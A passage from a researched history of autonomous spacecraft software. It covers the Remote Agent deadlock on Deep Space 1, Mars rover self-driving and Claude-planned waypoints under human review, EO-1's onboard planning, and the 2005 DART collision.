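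The executive's developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found these errors. But the bug that stopped the flight was in code that programmers wrote after the 1997 study ended. The group had set out to evaluate the method, not to approve Remote Agent for flight, and did not have the resources to check the whole executive. Building the model had taken 12 person-weeks, mostly spent simplifying the program by hand and translating it into SPIN's language. Repeating this for every new version would have taken a lot of work.

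### A weekend search for the flight bug

After the deadlock, the Remote Agent team challenged the Ames researchers to find the bug themselves. The researchers received the executive's source code on Friday 21 May and gave themselves until Monday. They knew only that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process.

One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. It passed them to a second group without revealing where it thought the error was. By Sunday morning the second group had written a small model in Java, which a program called Java PathFinder translated for SPIN. SPIN found the same deadlock that had happened in flight.

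The result is impressive for a weekend's work, but members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997, which Havelund and colleagues say helped greatly to narrow the search. People found the suspicious code by reading it, then used the model checker to confirm that it could fail. The researchers had also simplified the program by hand. For instance, they kept the number of states small by restarting the event counter at 0 after it reached 2, but they had not proved that this preserved every error. They later built a tool that made such simplifications automatically and checked them.

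Garret says the bug also got through because a programmer bypassed a safeguard in the executive's programming language. Garret had designed the language to prevent deadlocks, and he told Bell that the team had a formal proof that it did. The proof assumed that programmers would use only the language's own constructs, but one programmer who could not get a function to work that way used a lower-level Lisp command, which bypassed the protection. Garret blames himself for not having explained the rule to him. The published fragment of the faulty code is consistent with this account, as it reads the event counter with a notation that Lisp programmers use to reach the internal parts of another module. However, Havelund and colleagues describe a search for errors in a simplified model, which would not prove that the language was free of deadlocks.

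Later work at Ames supported the case for such tools. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, reports a controlled experiment on the executive of the K9 rover, a research robot. Model checking and two other analysis methods each outperformed traditional testing, especially at finding errors in how threads interact.

### The team's lessons

Remote Agent consisted of general-purpose reasoning programs, called engines, and models that described Deep Space 1. Before the flight, the team focused its formal tests on the models and expected these tests to reveal any errors in the engines too. Fewer than 10 percent of the planner's problem reports concerned its engine, and the last of these dated from September 1998. Bernard and colleagues still consider this approach reasonable for code that has worked unchanged for years with many different models, but not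 for newer code such as the faulty part of the executive. They recommend thorough testing of the engines and, where appropriate, mathematical verification. This is expensive, but missions can share the cost by using the same engines with new models.

Telemetry was more successful, as the record of internal messages helped the team narrow down both failures quickly. Bernard and colleagues advise developers to design telemetry early and use it as their main way of finding bugs on the ground, so that they discover any missing information while they can still connect to the machine directly.

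Operators also had to give the software its goals, "a black art" that only one or two members of the Remote Agent team had mastered. The team had the new scenario ready overnight because those people were available. A mission with its own operators would have needed simpler tools, and Bernard and colleagues recommend graphical timelines and automatic checks for conflicting goals.

The hardest problem was predictability. Doubts about it had made operators wary of the planner from the start, and the developers became nervous too when the planner's search in flight looked different from its search on the ground. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort was similar to the objections raised by critics of autonomy.

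They argue that operators should not expect complete predictability and can build confidence by testing individual behaviours. The planner had never received that particular combination of asteroids, but the team had tested how it handled each picture request on its own.

This argument holds only if the individual behaviours do not interfere with one another. In the deadlock, two threads that normally worked well together failed because of their timing. Bernard and colleagues also report that errors in the models often came from unexpected interactions between parts that rested on different assumptions. They concede that nobody yet had a method for describing how Remote Agent would behave in new situations, so it was hard to tell operators exactly where its limits were.

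### Full marks and a "political disaster"

Rayman reported on 23 May that the test had accomplished 100 percent of its planned objectives, and the team's reports give the same figure. The objectives were abilities to demonstrate. For example, the planner had to reject a low-priority goal it could not achieve, the executive had to recognise that a plan had failed, and Livingstone had to accept a correction from the ground. No objective required Remote Agent to run for a minimum time without failure or human help, so it could meet them all despite the deadlock.

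Remote Agent's record looks weaker when measured by operating time. The team had planned a 48-hour run. Remote Agent worked for about 20 hours before the team noticed the deadlock, and for another six on Friday. It had two real software problems in those 26 hours, and the first ended the run. This is far too little data for a useful estimate of mean time between failures, but it gives no reason to think that Remote Agent could have run unattended for months.

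In *The Remote Agent Experiment*, the abstract of a talk at Google, Garret (2012) calls the experiment "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster". According to Garret, it was the reason NASA had not flown an autonomous mission since.

NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite later flew software that planned its own observations, so the claim that no autonomous mission followed is wrong if taken literally. Freed and colleagues, who worked at or with NASA, list it and Remote Agent among the few exceptions to a general rule that mission managers did not fly such software. They call both exceptions partial, because Remote Agent controlled only part of its spacecraft and Earth Observing-1 received its software after completing its main mission. Garret's abstract also makes the narrower claim that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control before or since,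 but by the standard of Freed and colleagues, Remote Agent would not count as fully autonomous control either.

Garret's claim about the general reluctance is better supported. Freed and colleagues write that managers usually considered intelligent control software an unacceptable risk. They give as reasons that people find the software's decisions hard to inspect, that researchers often write it to produce new results rather than to meet flight standards, and that a mission is often the first to use a particular system. They do not blame the 1999 flight.

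Much of the political damage also came before the flight. In a statement reproduced on the weblog lemonodor (2002), Garret wrote that the budget and schedule were impossibly tight from the start. When the work fell behind, the engineer responsible for integration told a large review meeting that Lisp was the main cause, and the project then reduced Remote Agent to an experiment. That happened in 1997, two years before the deadlock, which may have confirmed doubts that already existed. Garret told Bell about other causes: nobody was in charge of combining the work of four teams from three institutions, the technology threatened the jobs of people who ran spacecraft, and his own bluntness had offended colleagues.

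The developers saw the aftermath very differently. Nayak and colleagues wrote in 1999 that NASA missions had become more willing to use highly autonomous systems. Remote Agent also shared NASA's Software of the Year award. Bernard and colleagues listed possible uses on a Mars lander, a group of space telescopes and two experimental spaceplanes, the X-34 and X-37. These were mostly prototypes and plans, and NASA cancelled the X-34 in 2001 before it made a powered flight.

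Freed and colleagues suggest that the best source of trust in complex software may be a long history of use by many different people. Remote Agent had cost $8 million and had done 26 hours of useful work in space. By early 2000 its developers had already rewritten the planner and Livingstone in C++, and they planned to rewrite the executive in C. The next mission would therefore have received largely new code.

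## Mars rovers: plans made on Earth, driving done on board, 1997–2026

NASA's Mars rovers have done some of their own driving since 1997, while people on Earth decided what they would do each day and when. No rover scheduled its own activities until 2023, although Remote Agent had planned a spacecraft's activities on board in 1999, for about a day in total. JPL has operated all five rovers: Sojourner (landed in 1997), the twins Spirit and Opportunity (2004), Curiosity (2012) and Perseverance (2021).

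### The daily cycle

Rover teams count in sols, Martian days that last about 40 minutes longer than days on Earth. A planning cycle runs like this:

1. After its drive, the rover sends pictures and telemetry to Earth, mostly through spacecraft orbiting Mars. Engineers check its condition and work out where it has stopped.
2. Scientists request observations, and engineers fit them into the available time, energy and data volume. Specialists called rover planners draw the route as a series of waypoints, fixed locations at which the rover takes up its next instructions.
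3. The team simulates the commands and reviews them against the safety rules.
4. NASA's Deep Space Network, a set of large radio antennas, transmits the plan.
5. The rover carries out the plan alone. The team learns what happened from the next set of data.

The signal delay, about 20 minutes each way in December 2025, rules out steering a rover by hand.

A task takes more cycles if people check the result of each step before they command the next. Perseverance, for example, grinds flat patches into rocks so that its instruments can examine fresh material from a few centimetres away. The team always waits for pictures of the finished patch before it brings the instruments close, because grinding occasionally shatters the rock (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025, *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*).

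The whole job used to take three cycles, one of them just for choosing a safe spot. A tool called Target Wizard then cut the time needed to check a candidate spot from hours to seconds, which saved a cycle but left the team without close-up pictures of the rock. Without those pictures, the team accepted 87 percent confidence in the drill's placement where an error would lose only time or data, but still required 99.7 percent where an error could damage the rover.

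### MAPGEN

Scientists on the Spirit and Opportunity missions asked for more observations each day than a rover could make. The ground team had a few hours to choose among them and arrange them into a plan that broke no rules. From 2004 it did this with MAPGEN, a program from NASA's Ames Research Center. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues explain in *MAPGEN* that the program combined an existing editor, which also calculated resource use, with a planner that reasoned about constraints. The planner descended from Remote Agent's, but it ran on Earth, and people approved every plan before it was sent to the rover.

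MAPGEN was a "mixed-initiative" system, meaning both the person and the software could build and change the plan. Suppose the rover has to photograph a rock before touching it with its arm, and stow the arm before driving. A human planner selects these activities and asks MAPGEN to place them. The software finds start times that satisfy the rules and leave enough energy. If the planner then moves the drive an hour earlier, the software moves the arm work and photographs earlier too. If there is no room for them, it limits how far the drive can move.

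The planners readily left this bookkeeping to the software, but they were less willing to accept a complete plan from it. Although MAPGEN could fill a whole sol by itself, planners mostly added activities a few at a time so they could follow how the plan took shape, and they moved activities by hand when they disliked the result. Many of their preferences, such as the best light for a picture, were not in the software's rules. They also wanted to know why an activity would not fit, which MAPGEN often could not explain.

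*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes shortcomings in the system and work to correct some of them. The ground team nevertheless still used MAPGEN every day after more than two years, according to Bresina and Morris in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*. Remote Agent's operators had been uneasy about a planner whose plans nobody approved. With MAPGEN, users could inspect and change every activity, and correcting the software's mistakes took some editing time.

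### From 20 measurement points to 600,000

Sojourner's operators chose its waypoints, and the rover avoided rocks on the way. To do this, it had to stop every 13 centimetres, according to *NASA's Perseverance rover sets record for longest Mars drive on autopilot*. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that Sojourner assessed the ground ahead using 20 measurement points, whereas Perseverance uses 600,000 each time it looks.

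| Rover | Years of driving | Distance | Driving on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sojourner | 1997 | 0.1 km | Avoided rocks, with a stop every 13 cm |
| Spirit | 2004–2010 | 7.7 km | Self-driving software used for about 5% of the two rovers' distance |
| Opportunity | 2004–2018 | 45.2 km | As on Spirit |
| Curiosity | Since 2012 | 38.1 km by October 2026 | Planned its own routes of up to about 100 m |
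| Perseverance | Since 2021 | 45.2 km by October 2026 | Software examined the terrain for more than 90% of the distance |

Spirit and Opportunity had self-driving software called AutoNav, but the team did not use it for about 95 percent of their distance, partly because it took longer. The rovers had to stand still while a slow computer processed each set of pictures, so a route drawn by people was much faster wherever the team could see the ground well enough. Perseverance has a second computer just for images, which NASA says removes the need to pause. A JPL engineer quoted in Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* puts the improvement over Curiosity at four or five times.

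*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 2025 Perseverance had averaged 93 metres an hour when it steered around hazards itself and 82 when it followed a path sent from Earth. Verma and colleagues say that the operations team often chooses autonomous driving because it is no slower. The rover's longest drive in one sol is 411.7 metres. Universe Today reports a stretch of 699.9 metres without human review, so the rover must have continued on a later sol before anyone on Earth had checked its progress.

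### How Perseverance judges the ground

AutoNav needs a map of the terrain under and around the rover before it can choose a path. Drivers on Earth therefore direct the first few metres themselves, a step that engineers call "crawling on to the map". In JPL's *Perseverance's Sol 200 Auto-Nav Drive*, a video of a 175-metre drive in 2021, this took 8 metres. From there the rover repeats a cycle:

1. Two cameras photograph the ground from slightly different positions. The software compares the pictures to calculate distances, and adds the result to a three-dimensional map.
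2. It considers a number of possible paths towards the next waypoint. For each it estimates where every wheel could end up after about a metre, with a wider margin where it expects the wheels to slip.
3. It rejects a path if the rover might tilt too far, if a wheel might drop too deep or if a rock might touch the underside. It also rejects any path through a "keep-out zone", an area that the planners have marked as dangerous.
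4. The rover drives along the best remaining path.
5. It compares new pictures with earlier ones to measure how far it has actually moved. This method, visual odometry, reveals slipping that a count of wheel turns would miss.

At 60 percent slip, the wheels turn far enough for ten metres while the rover advances only four. A slip measurement, like a tilt sensor, can stop a drive that looked safe in advance. The settings for all these checks come from people, and Verma and colleagues report how some of them changed:

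| Check | When the rover makes it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted tilt | Before it takes a path | 16° at first, 20° from April 2024, 24° from August 2024 |
| Clearance under the rover | Before it takes a path | 25 cm, later 20 cm |
| Actual tilt | Eight times a second | 25° |
| Actual slip | During the drive | 60%, with up to 80% allowed on selected terrain from late 2024 |

If no path passes the checks, the rover stops and waits for a new plan. The software records this as a fault, but the team usually regards it as correct behaviour because the rover has avoided an obstacle nobody knew about. Even a perfect autonomous drive ends with a fault when the time allotted for driving runs out. A count of faults would therefore be a poor measure of how well the rover drives.

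Position errors can also end a drive. As small errors add up, the software enlarges the keep-out zones to allow for them, and after a long enough drive the zones block every path. This is more cautious than RHINO's imaginary fence in the Bonn museum, but it makes the rover stop more often.

#### Two months without a path

In March 2024 Perseverance reached rocky, uneven ground where AutoNav repeatedly found no path. For two months, planners drove it only as far as they could see a safe route in its latest pictures. It averaged 43 metres per driving sol, compared with 130 metres for AutoNav drives. The difference overstates what AutoNav contributes, because the ground was also harder to cross than anywhere the rover had been before.

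A team of planners, analysts and the software's developers looked for limits that were stricter than necessary. They raised the permitted tilt and reduced the clearance, and ran thousands of simulated drives to check the tilt settings before raising them again that August. The separate 25-degree limit on actual tilt stayed in place. By loosening these limits, the team made the rover less cautious in every later path decision.

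### What "more than 90 percent" includes

On 8 December 2026, JPL's *NASA’s Mars Rovers Close Out Year of Records, New Science* (2026) gave the latest published share: Perseverance's self-driving software had evaluated the terrain for more than 90 percent of its distance. This wording is more exact than the frequent claim that the rover has driven 90 percent of the way by itself. The distances that Verma and colleagues give for the period up to September 2024 show the difference:

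| Type of driving | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The rover maps the terrain and steers around hazards | 22.3 km | 75.0% |
| The rover maps the terrain and stops at a hazard | 0.2 km | 0.6% |
| The rover maps the terrain but follows the path from Earth regardless | 4.6 km | 15.3% |
| The rover follows the path from Earth without mapping | 2.7 km | 9.1% |

The top three rows add up to 91 percent, but in the third, people chose the path and the software could not change it. Maimone and colleagues put the share in which the rover could steer around hazards at 75.28 percent in December 2025, hardly changed in over a year. The 75 percent figure is the better measure of how much of the steering the rover has taken over. Even when it could steer around hazards, the rover was heading for waypoints that people had set.

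### What neither the planners nor Spirit could detect

In the spring of 2009, Spirit was driving along the edge of a low plateau called Home Plate. One of its six wheels had failed three years earlier, so it drove backwards and dragged the wheel behind it. At a spot later named Troy, its wheels broke through a thin crust that had looked firm and into the loose sand below.

The planners had only pictures to go by, and the crust looked much like ground that Spirit had crossed safely. AutoNav would not have solved the problem either, because stereo cameras measure the shape of a surface, and this one's shape was harmless. The rover could measure slip only after its wheels were already slipping in the sand.

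JPL stopped driving Spirit and spent months testing escape manoeuvres with a rover in a sandbox on Earth. Attempts on Mars began in November, but a second wheel failed and Spirit moved only slightly. NASA gave up trying to free it in January 2010 and lost contact that March. Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, counts the incident among the hard lessons that explain why planners still draw routes carefully.

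Perseverance's team also misjudged the ground in the autumn of 2024, when it planned a climb up a slope called Summerland Trail. The team expected an easy climb because the surface resembled loose ground that both Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed, but the wheels got very little grip. Many drives stopped early at the slip limit, while the rover could still move, and the planners used the pictures from each stop to look for firmer ground. They noticed rocks showing through on the northern side and steered the rover towards them by driving it backwards and across the slope, and it reached the top.

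The slip check can fail where the ground has too little texture for visual odometry. In late 2024, visual odometry failed 34 times over 75 metres of bland terrain, and two drives ended early. Those 34 failures were 42 percent of all visual odometry failures on the mission up to December 2025. For the next drive, planners switched off the rule that normally stops the rover after repeated failures and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that limit because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned for 20 metres without moving it forward.

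The rover did not have all the information needed for that decision. Its software could detect that a measurement had failed, but the planners knew that the ground there had been firm on the preceding drives. They allowed a larger possible error for one drive, up to a limit based on what the rover could recover from.

### Choosing targets and times on board

When a rover arrives somewhere new, its instruments may have to wait a sol for someone on Earth to see the rover's images and pick a target. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) lets the rover use some of this time by picking targets itself. JPL installed it first on Opportunity, then on Curiosity in 2016, and later on Perseverance.

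On Curiosity, the AEGIS software picks targets for a laser that vaporises a tiny spot of rock so that an instrument can measure its composition. Scientists specify beforehand what they want, such as large, pale pieces of bedrock. AEGIS outlines the rocks in a picture, measures properties such as size, shape and brightness, and discards any rock that is out of range. It ranks the rest against the scientists' description and aims the laser at the best match. It can also correct the aim when people have chosen a very small target that the instrument would otherwise narrowly miss.

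No one approves the target the system chooses. Raymond Francis and colleagues, who deployed it on Curiosity, reported in 2017 that it had picked the most wanted type of material more than 93 percent of the time over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, compared with the roughly 24 percent they expected without it. A poor choice wastes one measurement, and the rover does not have to move to take it. This probably made it easier to leave the choice of target to software than the choice of where to drive.

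Perseverance also began scheduling part of its own day on 5 October 2023. Until then the ground team had fixed the time of each activity in advance, allowing extra time in case it ran slowly. If a drive with a two-hour slot finished in 90 minutes, the rover waited for half an hour. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, describe software called On Board Planner, which adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long each activity actually takes, and report much less idle time. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) gives the gain in scientific productivity as more than 10 percent.

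People still choose the activities, and On Board Planner decides when to run them. Remote Agent's planner chose the activities as well as their timing, but On Board Planner has now run for more than three years.

### Two drives with waypoints from Claude

Until December 2025, people set the waypoints. Planners studied pictures and slopes, then laid out points usually no more than 100 metres apart. On 8 and 10 December, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along waypoints from Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first drives on another world planned by AI.

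#### From orbital pictures to commands

The engineers gave Claude pictures from HiRISE, a camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and a digital model of the terrain's slopes. They also gave it data and written accounts from years of driving rovers. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude needed this preparation before it could place waypoints effectively.

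Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples in the pictures. It built a path from ten-metre segments, then criticised its own route and revised the waypoints. It wrote the plan in Rover Markup Language, a format JPL developed for Spirit and Opportunity, so that it could go through the same checks as a plan written by people. An annotated picture from NASA shows seven waypoints along the 10 December route, so they were closer together than the usual maximum spacing.

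Anthropic reports that Claude worked without the rover's own pictures from the ground, so JPL's statement that it used the same imagery and data as human planners is too broad. HiRISE orbital pictures have a resolution of 25 centimetres at best, according to Verma and colleagues. A rock tall enough to touch Perseverance's underside could therefore be only about one pixel wide.

#### What the engineers checked and changed

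The team ran the commands on the rover's "digital twin", a simulated copy that the team uses for every day's plan. The simulation checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands would work with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route.

The half a million variables describe the state of one simulated rover on one model of the terrain, so they are not independent tests of the route. A simulation can expose a faulty command or an excessive tilt, but it can't reveal a hazard that is missing from the terrain model, so it would not have detected the crust at Troy.

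The rover drivers also compared the route with pictures from the ground, which led to the one change that Anthropic describes. These pictures showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly than the view from orbit, so the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. Anthropic calls the changes minor, which seems fair given the length of the route. But sand is one of the few things on Mars that can end a rover's mission, and people with additional pictures were needed to judge it properly here.

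JPL's release says the route was created "without the input of human route planners". That describes Claude's draft, to which the drivers made a correction before the plan went to Mars.

#### What the rover did with the plan

Perseverance still used AutoNav between the waypoints. Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* gives AutoNav's range as up to 50 feet (about 15 metres). AutoNav could react to rocks too small for Claude to find in the orbital images, and Claude's route accounted for terrain hundreds of metres ahead that the rover's cameras could not yet show.

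JPL's animation of the second drive shows the software evaluating several possible paths in front of the rover. In NASA's annotated picture, the actual track follows the planned one very closely, with small deviations. Neither organisation has published the size of these deviations or which obstacles caused them. The drive took two and a half hours and averaged 98 metres an hour, which is close to the rover's usual speed under AutoNav.

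| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Which data and instructions Claude received | JPL engineers |
| Where the waypoints should go | Claude |
| Whether the route was safe, and how to divide it at the narrow corridor | Rover drivers, with help from the simulation |
| Whether to send the plan | The mission team |
| Which path to take between waypoints, and whether to stop | Perseverance |

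On the ten-level scale of automation, Claude worked at level 5 because people had to approve the route it planned, and the rover's own choices were at level 7.

#### How much the two drives prove

The drives show that a general-purpose model can produce a usable route in the format the rover needs, but they are weak evidence of safety. Two drives could succeed even if such routes often failed, reviewers had corrected the route beforehand, and AutoNav could have compensated for some of the remaining errors. Nobody has published a comparison with routes that human planners drew independently for the same ground.

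Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that the engineers estimate it will halve the time needed for route planning. The mission needs such savings. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, which cut its size by 53 percent. The mission replaced only 40 percent of them because of budget cuts.

Anthropic also expects operators to spend less time on training. Bainbridge's point about fading skills suggests they will spend more, since planners have learned to spot a badly placed waypoint largely by drawing routes themselves.

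### Driving in 2026

On 2 February 2026 Perseverance corrected its estimate of its position on Mars by itself. After driving 159 metres, it took five pairs of pictures, converted them into an overhead view and matched this view against an orbital map stored on board. Each correction lets the rover shrink its enlarged keep-out zones and drive farther before it needs help from Earth. A second test on 16 February also succeeded.

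The calculation runs on a commercial processor that JPL added for communication with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor is more than 20 times faster than the rover's main computers, but its memory has at least 46 faulty bits. The software avoids the known faulty bits and repeats the calculation, normally accepting a position only if two results agree to within about 10 centimetres. On 2 February, the first attempt failed and the next two gave identical answers.

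Some other improvements had to wait for people to test them. The mission installed new driving software on the rover on schedule in August 2025, but kept many of the new features switched off until the team could finish testing them. Testing was delayed because JPL had removed wheel motors from its test rover on Earth to find out how long the motors would last. With fewer staff, the team was still testing when Maimone and colleagues wrote their paper.

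Perseverance passed Opportunity's distance record on 11 October 2026, and NASA has extended its mission to about the end of 2028. Vandi Verma of JPL expects generative AI to help future rovers drive kilometres at a time with less work for their operators. So far, route planning with generative AI seems to have remained a trial. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, August 2026) still described it as a tool NASA was testing, and neither JPL nor Anthropic appears to have announced another drive with waypoints from Claude by early December.

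## Earth-orbiting spacecraft that decide for themselves, 2003–2026

NASA's Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a satellite in low Earth orbit, had about five contacts a day with the ground, of ten minutes each, so for more than 96 percent of the time nobody could reach it. Three missions of the 2000s gave people very different powers to intervene:

| | Before the spacecraft acted | While it was acting |
|---|---|---|
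| Earth Observing-1 | People chose the scenes it might photograph | People could send commands at each contact |
| DART | People programmed the whole flight | People could watch, but the spacecraft had no means of receiving commands |
| Orbital Express | People approved individual steps, and fewer of them as the mission went on | People could send commands, including an order to abort |

### A satellite that looked at its own pictures

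EO-1 photographed the ground with Hyperion, an instrument that records many narrow bands of the spectrum. Its operators used to select scenes 7 to 14 days in advance and then write the commands for each one. From 2003 a team led by JPL tested the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, software that could examine a picture on board and change the satellite's plan. Like Remote Agent, it had a planner and an executive. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* uses the volcano Etna to explain how they worked with the image analysis:

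1. People send up a list of targets and a table of the times at which the satellite will pass over them.
2. CASPER, the planner, schedules a picture of Etna. It makes sure that the satellite will be pointing the right way, with enough power and storage, and that the instrument will be ready.
3. The executive, called SCL after its Spacecraft Command Language, turns the schedule into commands, and the satellite takes the picture.
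4. The image analysis software counts the hot pixels and compares the number with the count from an earlier picture.
5. If it finds fresh lava, the satellite transmits the picture, and the software can request another on a later pass. If it finds nothing new, it can discard the picture and request the next target on the list.
6. CASPER changes the plan to make room for the request.

The image analysis was simple. It could use only 12 of Hyperion's bands, and six of those were reserved for detecting clouds. Most of the algorithms compared each pixel's brightness in a few bands with fixed thresholds, then counted the pixels that looked like lava, water or ice. Clouds or heavy smoke could make the flood algorithm fail.

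CASPER ran on a processor that executed about 8 million instructions a second, compared with 2 to 3 billion on a desktop computer of the time. The team therefore gave it a model of the satellite that tracked only a handful of resources, and it still needed tens of minutes to make a plan. People on the ground kept two of the harder jobs, calculating the times of the passes and managing the momentum of the reaction wheels, which spin to turn the satellite. EO-1 had three of these wheels instead of four, which made the momentum calculation unusually complicated.

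Before sending a command, SCL checked that the satellite was in the right state to accept it. Afterwards, it checked that the command had arrived and then that it had worked. The satellite's readings often arrived too slowly for all these checks, so the team omitted several of them for commands that had to be sent at an exact time. JPL concedes that SCL issued those commands much as an ordinary sequence would have. The satellite's original flight software still provided its own fault protection beneath the new software, which ran on the data recorder's processor rather than the main computer.

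### Twenty tests, each with a way back

The team had two months to test before the flight, with limited access to realistic equipment. Even two values for each of the 38 settings would have produced 275 billion combinations. The team had time for about 2,400 generated tests of two hours each, so it varied one setting at a time and planned to cover pairs of settings with the method Remote Agent's testers had used.

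In flight, engineers uploaded the software several days before each test. In the last hours before the test, the spacecraft usually took a few pictures on ordinary timed commands while CASPER and SCL idled in the background. After the software ran its test, the team reset the processor, which restarted with the original flight software. If a test went wrong, the operators could return to a system they knew.

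The first tests, in January 2004, only required the software to plan, take and transmit a picture. From March it also acted on what the pictures contained. To test the deletion of cloudy pictures, the team replaced the delete command with a dummy activity. The satellite transmitted every picture along with the software's decision, so people could look at the ones it would have deleted.

Flying the software revealed faults in the team's assumptions. For instance, Hyperion received the command to start recording several seconds late, a significant delay for a picture that takes eight seconds. The team had not seen the delay in ground tests because the testbed had no real instruments. They changed SCL's model to send the command earlier.

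By May 2004 the software had passed all 20 tests, five of each of four types. The mission adopted it as its main operations system in November, and from January 2005 it ran around the clock.

### What people still chose on EO-1

The software decided to photograph Etna again without human approval, and operators learned of the decision from the telemetry. But it was choosing among scenes that people had prepared. Operators had to upload the details of a follow-up picture before the analysis ran, and they considered that picture at the weekly scheduling meeting. If the follow-up clashed with a transmission to the ground, they usually kept the first picture and dropped the analysis, which left the software with no decision to make.

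The scientists wanted to give broader instructions, such as to keep photographing a volcano until the eruption stopped. This was difficult because the predicted time of a pass two weeks ahead could be wrong by a couple of seconds, a large part of the eight seconds a picture took. People also had to schedule data transmissions without knowing what the satellite would find.

Operators could override the software by sending commands during a contact, but these commands could also change the satellite's state in ways the software had not planned for. Such commands were one of four recorded sources of trouble on the mission. The others were programming errors, hardware faults and incorrect models of the spacecraft, which caused the most problems. The mission had no highly realistic testbed, so the team built simulators, and some of the assumptions behind them were wrong.

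By July 2005 the team had counted about 25 anomalies in 22 months, or roughly one every four weeks. Four of them caused the mission to lose images, while the satellite took more than 3,000 images under the software's control. Anomalies generally became more frequent after a new software release. This is a respectable record for an experiment that was not originally meant to run the satellite full time, though the count includes only the anomalies the team noticed.

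### Savings in money and data

EO-1's annual operating cost fell from $3.6 million in the 2005 financial year to $1.6 million in 2006. The mission manager attributed about $1 million of the reduction to the software, mainly because a smaller ground team no longer had to write detailed command sequences. When hardware faults disabled two ground stations that normally handled more than half of the satellite's contacts, automatic planning gave operators new schedules within hours.

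JPL also claims a hundredfold increase in scientific return. In a set of volcano, ice and flood observations, Hyperion recorded 97,350 megabytes, and the software reduced them to 837 for transmission. This 116-fold reduction in data would equal the gain in science only if the discarded data were worthless and the mission could fill the freed capacity with equally useful observations. The report's estimate of the gain from avoiding clouds is easier to defend. Clouds cover more than half of the middle latitudes at any time, so replacing cloudy pictures with clear ones could roughly double the number of usable pictures.

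The software was allowed onto the EO-1 satellite after the satellite had finished its main mission, and it remained in use for more than a decade, until NASA ended the EO-1 mission in March 2017. Remote Agent was never in use for that long.

### DART: a spacecraft that nobody could command

NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) on 15 April 2005. It was supposed to find MUBLCOM, a communications satellite launched in 1999, and manoeuvre around it within 24 hours, without human help. Its builder, Orbital Sciences Corporation, gave it no means of receiving commands. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the project considered this consistent with its aim of demonstrating autonomy.

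DART was far more independent of people than EO-1, but it was worse at changing its plans when something unexpected happened. Much of its software came from the Pegasus rocket and worked through a timed sequence of fixed commands, so it had little ability to adapt.

#### A reset every three minutes

DART's software constantly estimated the spacecraft's position and speed and compared the estimates with measurements from its sensors, including GPS receivers. If the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimates and started again from the main GPS receiver's figures. But this receiver's speed measurement was always wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, an error that adds up to 108 metres in three minutes if uncorrected. Each new position estimate therefore drifted away from the measured position until the software reset it again, about once every three minutes throughout the mission.

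The team had known about the receiver's error but never installed the correction. Most of them did not know that a late, poorly documented change had made the software use the receiver's speed measurement after a reset. The people testing the receiver thought nobody used that measurement, so they saw no need to fix the error. The simulator modeled the receiver's speed measurement as perfect, so the simulations did not expose the problem.

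A second late change kept the cycle of resets going. Shortly before launch, the team lowered the gain, a setting that determines how much the software relies on its own estimate rather than on the measurements. The lower gain made the software rely too heavily on the estimate. The investigators found that the original setting would have broken the cycle. Under pressure to launch on time, the project had not tested the new setting adequately.

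#### From fuel loss to collision

Each wrong position estimate led to unnecessary corrections that used fuel. Ground operators noticed the navigation trouble while DART was still approaching MUBLCOM. When DART began its close manoeuvres, they saw it using far more fuel than planned and realised that the mission would probably end early, but they could do nothing about it.

Near its target, the satellite MUBLCOM, DART was to switch from GPS to a laser instrument, the Advanced Video Guidance Sensor. At first this sensor supplied only the direction to MUBLCOM. It would supply the distance as well only after DART flew through a waypoint 200 metres behind the satellite, an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so the sensor never supplied the distance.

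The laser sensor's increasingly accurate directions lined DART up with MUBLCOM, while the faulty navigation data gave it the wrong distance and speed. Its collision avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact but relied on the same navigation data. When DART hit the satellite at 1.5 metres per second, its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and moving away at 0.3 metres per second.

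Less than four minutes later, DART calculated, again wrongly, that it was almost out of fuel, and began its programmed retirement. About 30 percent of its fuel remained. Nobody on the ground yet knew about the collision. The collision had pushed MUBLCOM into a higher orbit, but the satellite recovered after an automatic reset. DART fully or partly met 11 of the mission's 27 objectives, but none of the 14 for close-range flight. The project cost $110 million, up from the $47 million originally proposed.

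#### Would a command link have helped?

Operators had noticed DART's navigation trouble before the close approach began, so with a command link they might have held the spacecraft at a distance while engineers looked for the cause. They would have had much less chance of preventing the collision in the last minutes before it. DART's telemetry showed the same wrong distance that its software was using, and operators would have had only 83 seconds to conclude that the navigation data was wrong.

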